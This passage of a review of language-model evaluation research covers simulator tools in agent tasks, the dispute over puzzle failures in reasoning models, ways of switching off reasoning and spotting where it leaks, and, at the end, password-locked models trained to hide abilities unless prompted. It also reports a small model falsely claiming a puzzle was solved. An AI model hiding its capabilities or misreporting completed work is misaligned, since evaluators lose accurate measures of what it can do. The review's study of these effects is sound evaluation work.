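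gain where the tool was used = 12 ÷ 0.203 ≈ 59 points

The counts suggest that saving the simulator for games the model would otherwise have lost does not explain an effect that large. GPT-5 won 49 of the 64 games without the simulator and 57 with it. Twelve losses became wins and four wins became losses, so 16 results changed. But the model queried the simulator in only 13 games, so at least three results changed in games without a query.

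The formula's assumption therefore fails here, possibly because a model's play can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting used in these tests. If the simulator made no difference, 16 changed results would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. The share of GPT-5's moves that were valid rose from 35% to 52% with optional access, so the added instructions may also have helped it play correctly, whether or not it made a query. Running the no-simulator mode twice would show how many results change by chance, and a dummy simulator would show the effect of the instructions.

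### Asking, reading and acting

Qian and colleagues attribute the poor results to models querying the tool at the wrong time or about the wrong thing, misreading the result, or failing to act on it.

Many models called the tool too rarely to get much information from it, and when they did, they often simulated only the action they already favoured. Simulating one action can show that a plan is bad, as it did on the icy grid, but not which plan would be better. Qian and colleagues suggest having the model propose several options, simulate each and compare the results.

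Misreading was most common on the picture questions. A vague request to the video generator produced an ambiguous scene, which the model took as support for a wrong answer. In the agent tasks, models mainly had trouble acting on the result. They repeated the same moves or kept revising their plans without making progress. Episodes with more queries had lower success rates, though models may have used more queries on hard tasks.

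The researchers identified these failures by examining 60 cases by hand and listing the causes. GPT-4o then labelled the remaining cases by comparing a model's episodes with and without the simulator. Its label for the main cause matched the human label in 82% of the 60 cases. The labels are still judgements about what went wrong, since nobody corrected the supposed cause and reran the episode.

The instructions may also have contributed to the problem. On FrozenLake, the prompt described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", although the simulator was an exact copy of the game. A model that relied on its own judgement over the simulator's output was to some extent following the prompt.

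### A redrawn board or a list of numbers

The simulator in those agent tasks returned pictures, which the models had to interpret. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the form of a tool's output matters. They tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 hard Bridges puzzles, in which the solver connects numbered islands on a 10×10 grid so that each island has the stated number of bridges, no bridges cross and all the islands form one network.

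The model could place bridges on a board kept by outside software, which rejected illegal moves. It could also request the board as a text grid or a numerical summary that included how many bridges each island still needed. Other tools listed the legal moves and the groups of connected islands. No tool suggested a move. The tools mostly reported the current position, so they weren't outcome queries in the strict sense, but the model still had to use replies from outside software, as it would with an outcome query.

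| Tools | Puzzles solved | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25,640 |
| Move and redraw | 26% | 28,308 |
| Move, redraw and numeric summary | 42% | 22,784 |
| Same, plus legal moves | 44% | 19,570 |
| Same, plus connected groups | 48% | 18,030 |
| All tools, including possible links between groups | 50% | 17,571 |
| Move and numeric summary, no redraw | 46% | 27,301 |
| All tools except redraw | 50% | 22,294 |

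With only the move and redraw tools, the model solved fewer puzzles than with no tools at all. It called the redraw tool about 12 times per puzzle. The drawing contains everything needed to check the position, but to count an island's bridges the model must interpret the characters in four directions, whereas the summary gives the number directly.

With 50 puzzles per condition, several of these differences are too small to interpret. Removing the redraw tool from the agent with the numeric summary raised the score from 42% to 46%, a difference of two puzzles. Even the 10-point gain from having all the tools has a margin of error of about ±19 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The 24-point gap between the redraw tool alone and the full set is more convincing because it exceeds its margin of error of about ±18 points.

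The summary contains quantities that the model would otherwise have to calculate from the drawing, as Maniparambil and colleagues acknowledge, so it helps both by using an easier format and by doing some of the model's work. In another experiment, they changed only the format. When they gave DeepSeek the same 50 puzzles without tools but wrote each grid as integers separated by commas, its score rose from 40% to 74%. The commas made the tokens follow the squares, whereas in the original drawings one token could span parts of two neighbouring squares, which made it harder for the model to line up the rows.

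The integer format did not help with every puzzle. On Undead, where the solver places monsters among mirrors, it lowered DeepSeek's average score across three difficulty levels from 44% to 18%. A designer would have to test a simulator's reply format on each task. An experimenter who finds no benefit from a query tool should try another format before concluding that the model can't use predictions.

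### Building a system without test runs

The strongest result in favour of simulation comes from *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to build working models of physical systems, such as an electric axle or an aircraft that takes off vertically, in the design software Simulink. The agent normally builds a system as a diagram of connected blocks, runs it and corrects the faults. These trial runs act as outcome queries, because the agent can see how a design behaves before submitting it. The scoring software also runs the submitted design in Simulink, under test conditions that the agent hasn't seen.

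Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, scored 42.86 out of 100 on the full set of 101 tasks. Zhang and colleagues then chose ten tasks on which it had done well, one from each of ten engineering fields, and disabled the command for running simulations. The agent could still build, inspect and compile its designs. The table gives averages over three runs of each task.

| Measure | With simulation | Without simulation |
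|---|---|---|
| Delivered a design | 100% | 53% |
| Design ran | 100% | 33% |
| Design met the basic requirements | 100% | 13% |
| Overall score | 78.46 | 7.88 |

Choosing tasks this way exaggerates the fall of about 70 points, but luck can't explain all of it. Even if the agent's score with simulation had dropped to its overall average of 42.86 on new runs, the gap would still be 35 points.

Most of the fall in score comes from designs that scored zero for failing a basic requirement. Only 4 of the 30 runs without simulation met the requirements, and those four averaged about 59 points. In 14 runs, the agent delivered no design. Saving a file doesn't require a simulation, so the missing command seems to have disrupted the agent's way of working as well as depriving it of predictions. The score of 7.88 is therefore for an agent that lost a tool it normally relies on, and it might have been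 higher with a dummy command, or with instructions or a scaffold designed for working without simulation.

### Missing information or saved computation

A query supplies missing information if it would help even a solver that had the same text and pictures as the model, had unlimited time, and never made careless mistakes; otherwise, it only saves computation. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) traces a similar distinction between classical theory, which values information by the better decisions it allows, and later work, which weighs the computation used against the benefit.

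The query about B3 supplies missing information, because the model's map doesn't show the ice. A tool can do the same for an agent that has to report on the behaviour of a system it knows little about. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) describes agents that answer engineering questions by running simulations. Without the simulations, the agents relied on general knowledge and gave answers too vague for engineers to use.

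An outcome query has a clearer advantage when a wrong action is hard to undo, such as pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban. The advantage is less clear in Navigation. A query there can show the view from a place the agent hasn't reached, but a real step also reveals the view, takes one turn just as the query does, and is usually easy to reverse.

The FrozenLake pictures used by Qian and colleagues show every hole, so a careful solver could predict each move without help unless the figure slides at random. Querying the simulator replaces computation that strong models can often do themselves. GPT-5 won 77% of the games without the simulator, which left limited room for improvement. The Bridges tools also replace computation, but DeepSeek did that computation unreliably. Half of its final boards broke the rules without the tools, and almost none did with them.

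SimuVerity shows that a tool that reports outcomes can help as much by saving computation as by supplying missing information. In principle, a Simulink diagram and the software's rules determine how the design will behave. But to work out that behavior in writing, a model would have to solve many linked equations for thousands of moments in time, which no current model could do within a practical number of tokens.

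An experimenter can separate the two benefits by putting the hidden facts in the prompt. On the icy grid, the experimenter would mark the icy squares on the map and run the agent with and without the query tool. If the tool helped on the original map but makes no difference on the marked one, its benefit came from revealing the ice. If it still helps on the marked map, it is also saving the model work or catching its mistakes.

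## A worked dispute: puzzles solved with and without aids

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that language models fail completely on some well-known puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. They gave the models room to write but no tools. Critics replied that some of the answers were too long to write out, some of the puzzles had no solution, and the same models could write short programs to solve puzzles they had failed by hand. The rules of these puzzles give all the information needed to solve them, so a tool can only save the models work, as the simulations did in SimuVerity.

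### Four puzzles that grow

| Puzzle | Task at size *N* | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first peg to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers along a row with one empty square, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
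| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for *N* = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks from two stacks into one, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *N* |

Each model had to write the complete list of moves, which a simulator then checked. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for reasoning and answer together.

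Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its native reasoning on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, with DeepSeek-V3, which was not. The DeepSeek models differ in their training, so only the Claude comparison turns reasoning on and off within a single model.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without native reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, native reasoning helped, even when the other models could make several attempts with the same total number of tokens. On the largest puzzles, every model scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they started to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of tokens left.

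In another test, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm gives every move, so this is good evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps. The algorithm for Checker Jumping only tries each legal move in turn and backs up from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search, so the lack of improvement there is less surprising.

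### The length of the answers

Length matters most for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table gives the number of tokens in one copy of the move list, at eight or ten tokens a move. Lawsen (2025) used the ten-token figure in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* after checking with OpenAI's tokenizer.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 8 a move | Tokens at 10 a move |
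|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 8,388,600 | 10,485,750 |

With 13 disks, the list alone exceeds 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed. The original experiments used up to 20 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues later removed all puzzles with more than 12. Even 12 may be too many, because their prompt told the models to include the full list when exploring solutions in their reasoning, and a second copy in the answer would bring the total to at least 65,520 tokens.

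Length does not explain the failures at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the budget. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit but argues that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models usually make a wrong move long before they run out of room. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. A model that only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

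*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with native reasoning off. On seven disks it made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and, at move 63 of the 127 required, wrote that all the disks had arrived.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so no single reply had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often moving back and forth without breaking any rules.

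### A small error rate and a sudden collapse

A small, steady error rate can cause a sudden drop in accuracy, because errors accumulate over a long list of moves, as they do over a simulator's predictions. If a model got each move right 99.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi 53% of the time with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and less than 1% with ten.

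In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report similar collapses on nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They take an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that models match patterns instead of carrying out an algorithm. But their paper also includes the same calculation, which predicts a steep fall even for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips. They also define the collapse threshold as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, so any model whose accuracy declines has a threshold.

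A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the failures, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, so its error rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle. Random token sampling isn't the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with 8 disks under ordinary sampling, but failed at that size at temperature zero.

### River crossings without a solution

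River Crossing with a three-person boat can be solved only for five or fewer pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for every puzzle with four or more pairs, and originally included puzzles with six or more. Lawsen pointed out that these were impossible and argued that the scoring penalised models for recognising this, but quoted no model that had recognised it.

The criticism of the impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say they made the change because larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which alters the structure of the problem. They add that most models already failed at three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so neither impossibility nor length explains the failure.

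Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossing puzzles, running each one ten times. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle can be solved with an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, repeated until everyone is across after 197 crossings. The smaller ones have no such shortcut and few valid solutions. Gemini's success shows that a model can correctly write a list of nearly 200 moves when the same two steps repeat.

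### The same puzzles with Python and a scratchpad

Lawsen asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no counts and calls the test preliminary.

In July 2025, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, published a fuller comparison. They tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 32B with its native reasoning off and on. Each model attempted each puzzle five times at sizes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, under four conditions:

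- Direct: the model writes the list of moves.
- Think-and-Execute: the model writes Python-like code and then works through it itself, without an interpreter.
- Python: the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, a method called Program-of-Thought.
- Scratchpad: the model writes part of the list and some notes. A fresh call then continues from the notes, for up to five calls, and software joins the parts.

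The table gives the number of successes out of 30 for the two puzzles on which every model had some success.

| Puzzle and model | Direct | Think-and-Execute | Python | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 15 | 30 | 12 |
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 12 | 30 | 13 |
| Hanoi, Qwen 3, reasoning off | 6 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Hanoi, Qwen 3, reasoning on | 6 | 7 | 30 | 7 |
| Blocks World, DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
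| Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 15 | 30 | 21 |
| Blocks World, Qwen 3, reasoning off | 5 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Blocks World, Qwen 3, reasoning on | 10 | 9 | 30 | 6 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, all four models solved every size with Python, and none solved nine or more disks without it. The failures with the scratchpad are further evidence against the length explanation. Song and colleagues had introduced the scratchpad to get around limits on output length, and it let the models spread the list of moves over five calls. Nine disks need about 5,100 tokens, which fits even within DeepSeek-V3's output limit of 8,000.

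On Blocks World, Python helped much more when the model also used native reasoning. The two-by-two formula gives an interaction of 30 − 10 − 12 + 5 = 13 successes out of 30 for Qwen 3. But each model's score with Python is the same at every size, which suggests that each program worked for all sizes or for none. If so, the comparison is between two of five programs working and all five working, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

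The scratchpad more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's score on Blocks World but lowered the score of Qwen 3 with native reasoning from 10 to 6. The scratchpad condition also added three worked examples to the prompt, which may explain some of the gains.

None of the four models solved Checker Jumping at any size under any condition, and Song and colleagues conclude that some problems remain out of reach even with tools. But with three checkers of each colour, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, so a short search program would find the 15-move solution at once. The models can write Python, so their failures may reflect misread rules or a formatting problem, but the paper doesn't analyse the failed programs.

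Only DeepSeek-R1 had any success on River Crossing. It solved one of the five three-pair puzzles directly, and with Python it scored four out of five at every size. Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes, but the puzzles with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs have no solution with those boats. Either they used a larger boat or their checker accepted illegal moves, so these scores aren't reliable.

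The paper's main claim, that reasoning models with tools consistently outperform models without native reasoning, is also too strong. The two kinds of model tied on the Tower of Hanoi when they had Python, and Qwen 3 did better on Blocks World with the scratchpad when reasoning was off than with it on.

Other tools have helped less. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on simplified Sokoban puzzles and found that performance declined when a solution needed more than 25 moves. Tools that check and solve problems written in a formal planning language brought only modest improvements. A solver can find the plan, but the model must first describe the puzzle correctly.

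### Sliding tiles without code

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves, so the answer fits in one reply. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on 50 of these puzzles without code or other tools. They argue that a search program would hide the planning and board-tracking they wanted to measure.

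GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 8% of the puzzles with only the rules in the prompt, 22% with three worked solutions, and 30% when the same three examples demonstrated a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a single puzzle under one prompt and none under the others, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Many answers contained illegal moves, which suggests that the models did not track the board correctly.

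Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. In the "repeat" condition, the model was given only that position. "Specific" feedback also described what had gone wrong, and "suggestive" feedback added the length of the shortest remaining solution. With suggestive feedback and the search examples, GPT-5-Thinking reached a 68% success rate. Its successful runs took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and used 49 moves when 21 would have been enough.

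Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both scored highest in the repeat condition, at 18%, so their gains came from extra attempts and saved progress, not from feedback on their mistakes. The saved position is also an aid, because outside software worked out where the valid moves led.

In the last condition, the model chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and software updated the board. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the limit of 50 moves. Schepanowski and Ling read this as a failure of planning, because the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. But each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the condition added help with legal moves while removing the model's record of its plan and of the positions it had already visited.

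### One move at a time with a known strategy

Models do much better working one move at a time when they already have a rule for choosing the next move. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the optimal strategies for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the model only had to carry them out, without outside tools. In one condition, the scaffold called the model separately for each step, showed it only the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Most models did better this way than when asked for the whole solution at once.

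OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, so repeating the call and taking the most common answer can remove most errors. In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps. Repeating the call doesn't help on those steps, because the most common answer is still the wrong move.

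Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model write out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed. The scaffold collected these longer answers from the current position and the one before it, then used them to choose the move. With 11 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs with single steps, 76% with voting and 100% with the eight-move lookahead. With 17 checkers of each colour, a solution takes 323 correct moves in a row, and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved the puzzle in 80% of runs.

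The models chose every move and worked out every new position. The scaffold stored the position, counted votes and controlled when to query the models again. With this help, newer models handled Checker Jumping puzzles far larger than those on which Shojaee and colleagues had seen performance collapse, so a failure in one long reply does not show that a model can't carry out the steps.

### Carrying out a procedure or finding one

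The two sides of the dispute tested different abilities. Shojaee and colleagues asked a model to find a procedure and write out every step, while Lawsen's test and the Python condition required only a procedure that a machine could carry out. The results differ most on the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks, which all four models tested by Song and colleagues solved in every attempt with an interpreter and never without one.

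Shojaee and colleagues defend their choice by comparing it to a calculus exam, where the teacher knows software can find the integral but wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison fits River Crossing with three pairs, where models went wrong as early as the fourth move. It fits the Tower of Hanoi less well, because a student who explains the method correctly and makes a mistake at move 100 has shown understanding but not accuracy.

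A working Hanoi program is also weak evidence of problem-solving. The puzzle is a common exercise for beginning programmers, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that its solution is probably in the models' training data. A model may be recalling the procedure instead of working it out.

To test finding a solution separately from carrying it out, an experimenter could invent a puzzle with no published solution and give it to a model in three conditions. In the first, the model would receive a complete procedure and carry it out in writing. In the second, it would write a program for an interpreter to run. In the third, it would have to find the moves and write them all out itself. A model that passed the first two and failed the third could find a solution and could carry one out, but could not do both together.

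## Whether a score with the aids off measures unaided capability

Some of the puzzle experiments turned off a model's native reasoning to see what it could do alone. The resulting score is too high if the model moves its reasoning somewhere else, and too low if the model could do the task alone but has only practised it with the aid. Whether reasoning elsewhere counts as a leak depends on which aids the experimenter meant to remove. A worked solution in the answer is acceptable if the experimenter meant to remove only the separate thinking stage, but not if they meant to remove all written steps.

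### Four ways to switch reasoning off

| Method | How it works | What the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider setting | A field in the request disables native reasoning | Write steps in the answer, tool calls or files |
| Instruction | The prompt asks for the answer alone | Reason anyway, in the answer or in native reasoning |
| Output cap | Software stops the text after a set number of tokens | Reason until it reaches the cap |
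| Pre-filled start | Software writes an empty or finished thinking stage, and the model continues from there | Write steps in the answer or start a new thinking stage |

The most direct way to turn off a model's reasoning is a provider setting, but some models don't have one. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their 5.1 versions return an error if a request disables thinking, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 accept such requests. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* lists an "off" value for Gemini 2.5 but nothing lower than "minimal" for Gemini 3. It also warns that older OpenAI reasoning models produce hidden reasoning tokens even when a developer sets Docker's thinking budget to "none", and that this value disables reasoning only from GPT-5.6 onwards.

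Whether thinking is on by default also depends on the model. Anthropic's *migration guide* explains that a request with no thinking field runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 and with thinking on Claude Opus 5. An experimenter who switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 by changing only the model's name would turn thinking on by accident. Setting effort to low is not equivalent to turning thinking off either. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at that level, so it may still think on hard ones.

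Instructions are less reliable. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models often reason even when the prompt tells them to answer directly.

Caps can end a run before the model has answered. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the thinking budget as a target that the model may not follow exactly, and the only hard limit covers thinking and answer together. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) used budget forcing, a cap that makes the model answer. When the model reached the limit, software ended any thinking still in progress and wrote "Final Answer:", so the model had to answer at once.

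Ma and colleagues pre-filled the thinking stage with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so that the model would go straight to its answer. *AdaptThink* (2025) uses a simpler version that leaves the stage empty. Both methods require control over the start of the model's output, which Ma and colleagues did not have for closed models. The survey cites a study that found that, after a pre-filled start, the model may answer directly, resume thinking and close the stage a second time, or reason in the answer without any marker.

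### Skipping the thinking stage

Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, with and without its thinking stage on seven sets of problems. On two sets of formal proofs, the model did about as well without thinking and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the mathematics and programming sets, it did worse without thinking when it had a single attempt, but it caught up when it had many attempts and needed only one correct answer.

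With equal token limits, the model often did better without the thinking stage. On AMC 2023 contest problems with a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% without the thinking stage and 28.9% with it. The limit probably cut off the reasoning before it produced anything useful. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with the thinking stage if it had only one attempt.

These results don't show that the model doesn't need written reasoning. It still wrote a step-by-step solution after the pre-filled stage, so the experiment removed only the search, backtracking and checking that normally come first. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, skipping the stage hardly reduced the number of tokens, which suggests that the model did much of the work in its answer instead.

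### Hybrid models with thinking off

Hybrid reasoning models can switch between a thinking mode and a direct mode using the same weights. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in direct mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B scored 24% and averaged 4,062 tokens per answer, while the older model scored 7% and averaged 1,729. Another language model, used as a judge, classified 92–100% of the direct-mode answers from three Qwen3 models as containing reasoning.

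That percentage may overstate how often the switch fails, because the judge counted any chain of steps in the visible answer, and the paper's sample prompt asks the model to "reason step by step". Experimenters who want answers without steps should first remove such phrases from the prompt.

Counting words such as "wait" and "hmm" can miss most of the reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B in direct mode wrote an average of 12,506 tokens but only 0.17 such words per AIME problem.

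Newer commercial models also leak. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 model configurations 2,415 questions about images, with thinking on and off. A judge model marked an answer as leaking if it contained draft analysis, self-correction or other traces of the reasoning process, but not if it gave only a short, polished explanation. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

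| Model | Leaking answers, thinking off | Leaking answers, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.3 | 4.0 | 67.1 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 74.9 |

The researchers chose questions that tend to provoke such failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The full results suggest that leaks can make native reasoning look less useful than it is. In five of the 25 configurations, fewer than 10% of answers leaked with thinking off, and turning thinking on raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average. In the other 20, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points. But three of those five are OpenAI models and the other two are from ByteDance's Seed series, so something else about these models may explain the difference.

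### Finding leaks in a transcript

Agents have more places to write than chatbots do. Suppose the agent on the icy grid has its native reasoning off and submits each move on a form with a field for the reason, followed by a field for the move. It can write "C2 is a wall, so go south and then east twice" in the reason field and use that text as a scratchpad for choosing the move. If the move field came first, the reason couldn't affect that move, but it could still affect later ones.

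| Where reasoning can go | Sign of a leak | What the experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | Drafts, self-corrections or intermediate results before the answer | Compare its length with that of a bare answer; have people check a sample of a judge model's labels |
| Code comments | Comments that weigh options or record results instead of explaining the code | Count the tokens in comments; ban comments in every condition |
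| Tool arguments | Sentences in a field that needs only a value, or commands that merely print text | Read the longest arguments; restrict what each field accepts |
| Notes and messages | Plans in files, or in messages to other agents | Compare files before and after each turn; remove write access that the task doesn't need |
| Resumed thinking stage | A second marker closing the stage | Search the raw output before any software cleans it |
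| Hidden reasoning | More billed output tokens than the visible text accounts for | Record the provider's token counts and the exact settings of every request |

A model may have reasoned even when its thinking field is empty, because newer Claude models leave the field empty unless the developer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. Computation inside forward passes, such as the work some models do during filler tokens, leaves no readable trace.

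Discarding runs with leaks would bias the score. In the image tests, wrong answers were usually longer than right ones and more often had leaks or related faults, so removing the faulty answers would tend to raise accuracy. It is better to prevent leaks and report the leak rate beside the score. On tasks with short answers, software can restrict the whole output to one letter or one move, but this isn't possible when the answer is a program or a report.

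### When the score is too low

A strict format may be unfamiliar to the model. Anthropic warns in its migration guide that Claude Opus 5 with thinking disabled occasionally writes a tool call as plain text. A scaffold would not execute that call, so the agent could fail a task even though the model had chosen the right action. Experimenters should count such failures separately from wrong choices. The SimuVerity agent had a similar problem, often delivering no design after it lost its simulation command.

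How developers train the direct mode also affects its score. *Path-Lock Expert* tests a model with a separate copy of the feed-forward block for each mode. This block is the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately, and the switch selects one copy for the whole answer. Wang and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary hybrid model from the same starting weights on the same 54,000 examples.

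With thinking off, the version based on Qwen3-4B solved 44.7% of the AIME problems, compared with 35.3% for the ordinary hybrid. It also wrote half as many tokens, so longer answers don't explain the gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 3.3% to 26.0%. The ordinary direct mode had apparently left some of the models' mathematical ability unused.

The evidence is limited, because there are only 30 AIME problems and the modified models have more weights in total. Neither model improved on GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU science and engineering questions rose from 59% to 92% with very short answers, a gain so large that it needs independent confirmation.

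### Retraining without the aid

An experimenter can check whether a score with the aid off understates what a model can do alone by training two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the aid and one without, and then testing both without it. The copies should get the same tasks and the same amount of training. If the copy trained without the aid does better, the other copy's score understates unaided capability.

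Wang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their 2025 study of hybrid models and found the opposite. They trained copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 80,000 examples, one with only direct answers and the other with a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. On the mathematics test MATH500, the direct-only copy scored 53.1% using 430 tokens per answer, while the hybrid copy in direct mode scored 77.4% using 2,971. Words such as "wait" appeared 64,622 times in the hybrid copy's answers and never in the other copy's.

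The hybrid copy's score was therefore too high as a measure of direct answering. The size of the error is uncertain because the direct-only copy's score may be too low. The direct-only copy learned from solutions in a different collection and did worse than the publicly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 59.9%. Weak training examples could explain part of the gap.

A copy that trains without the aid can also learn to leak. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, examined three hybrid models after further training in direct mode only. They averaged each original model's hidden states in the two modes and took the difference as a "thinking" direction. The further training usually moved the direct-mode states along this direction. Liu and Honavar then pushed the states back by the same distance while the model was answering, and calculated

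share of gain that depends on thinking = (trained score − score after the push) ÷ (trained score − original score)

If training raised a score from 25% to 45% and the push lowered it to 35%, the push would have removed half of the gain. In nine trained versions that had improved and moved towards thinking, the share removed ranged from 42% to 79%. Pushes in a random direction had almost no effect. Pushing the original models towards thinking, without training, produced 92–110% of the best trained version's gain.

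The remaining share isn't necessarily new direct ability, since one direction may not capture every form of thinking, as Liu and Honavar acknowledge. They also tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on competition mathematics. Still, an experimenter who retrains a model should also check its answers for leaks and compare their length with that of the original model's answers.

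### Recovering hidden abilities

Retraining a model on thousands of examples may teach it something new instead of revealing what it could already do, which is less likely with only a handful of examples. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well a little training recovers an ability that a model has but doesn't show. In their terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well on typical inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt that doesn't itself supply the skill would make it perform well.

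"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" describes models trained to hide their abilities. They answered well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model otherwise. The locked models were then trained on correct answers without the password. For programming and mathematics, a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one-letter answer carries little information.

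Recovery was less complete when the examples were poor. When trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models performed better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password. They also never fully recovered the ability to explain faults in code. When good examples weren't available but the researchers could score the model's own attempts, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, provided the initial examples were good enough.

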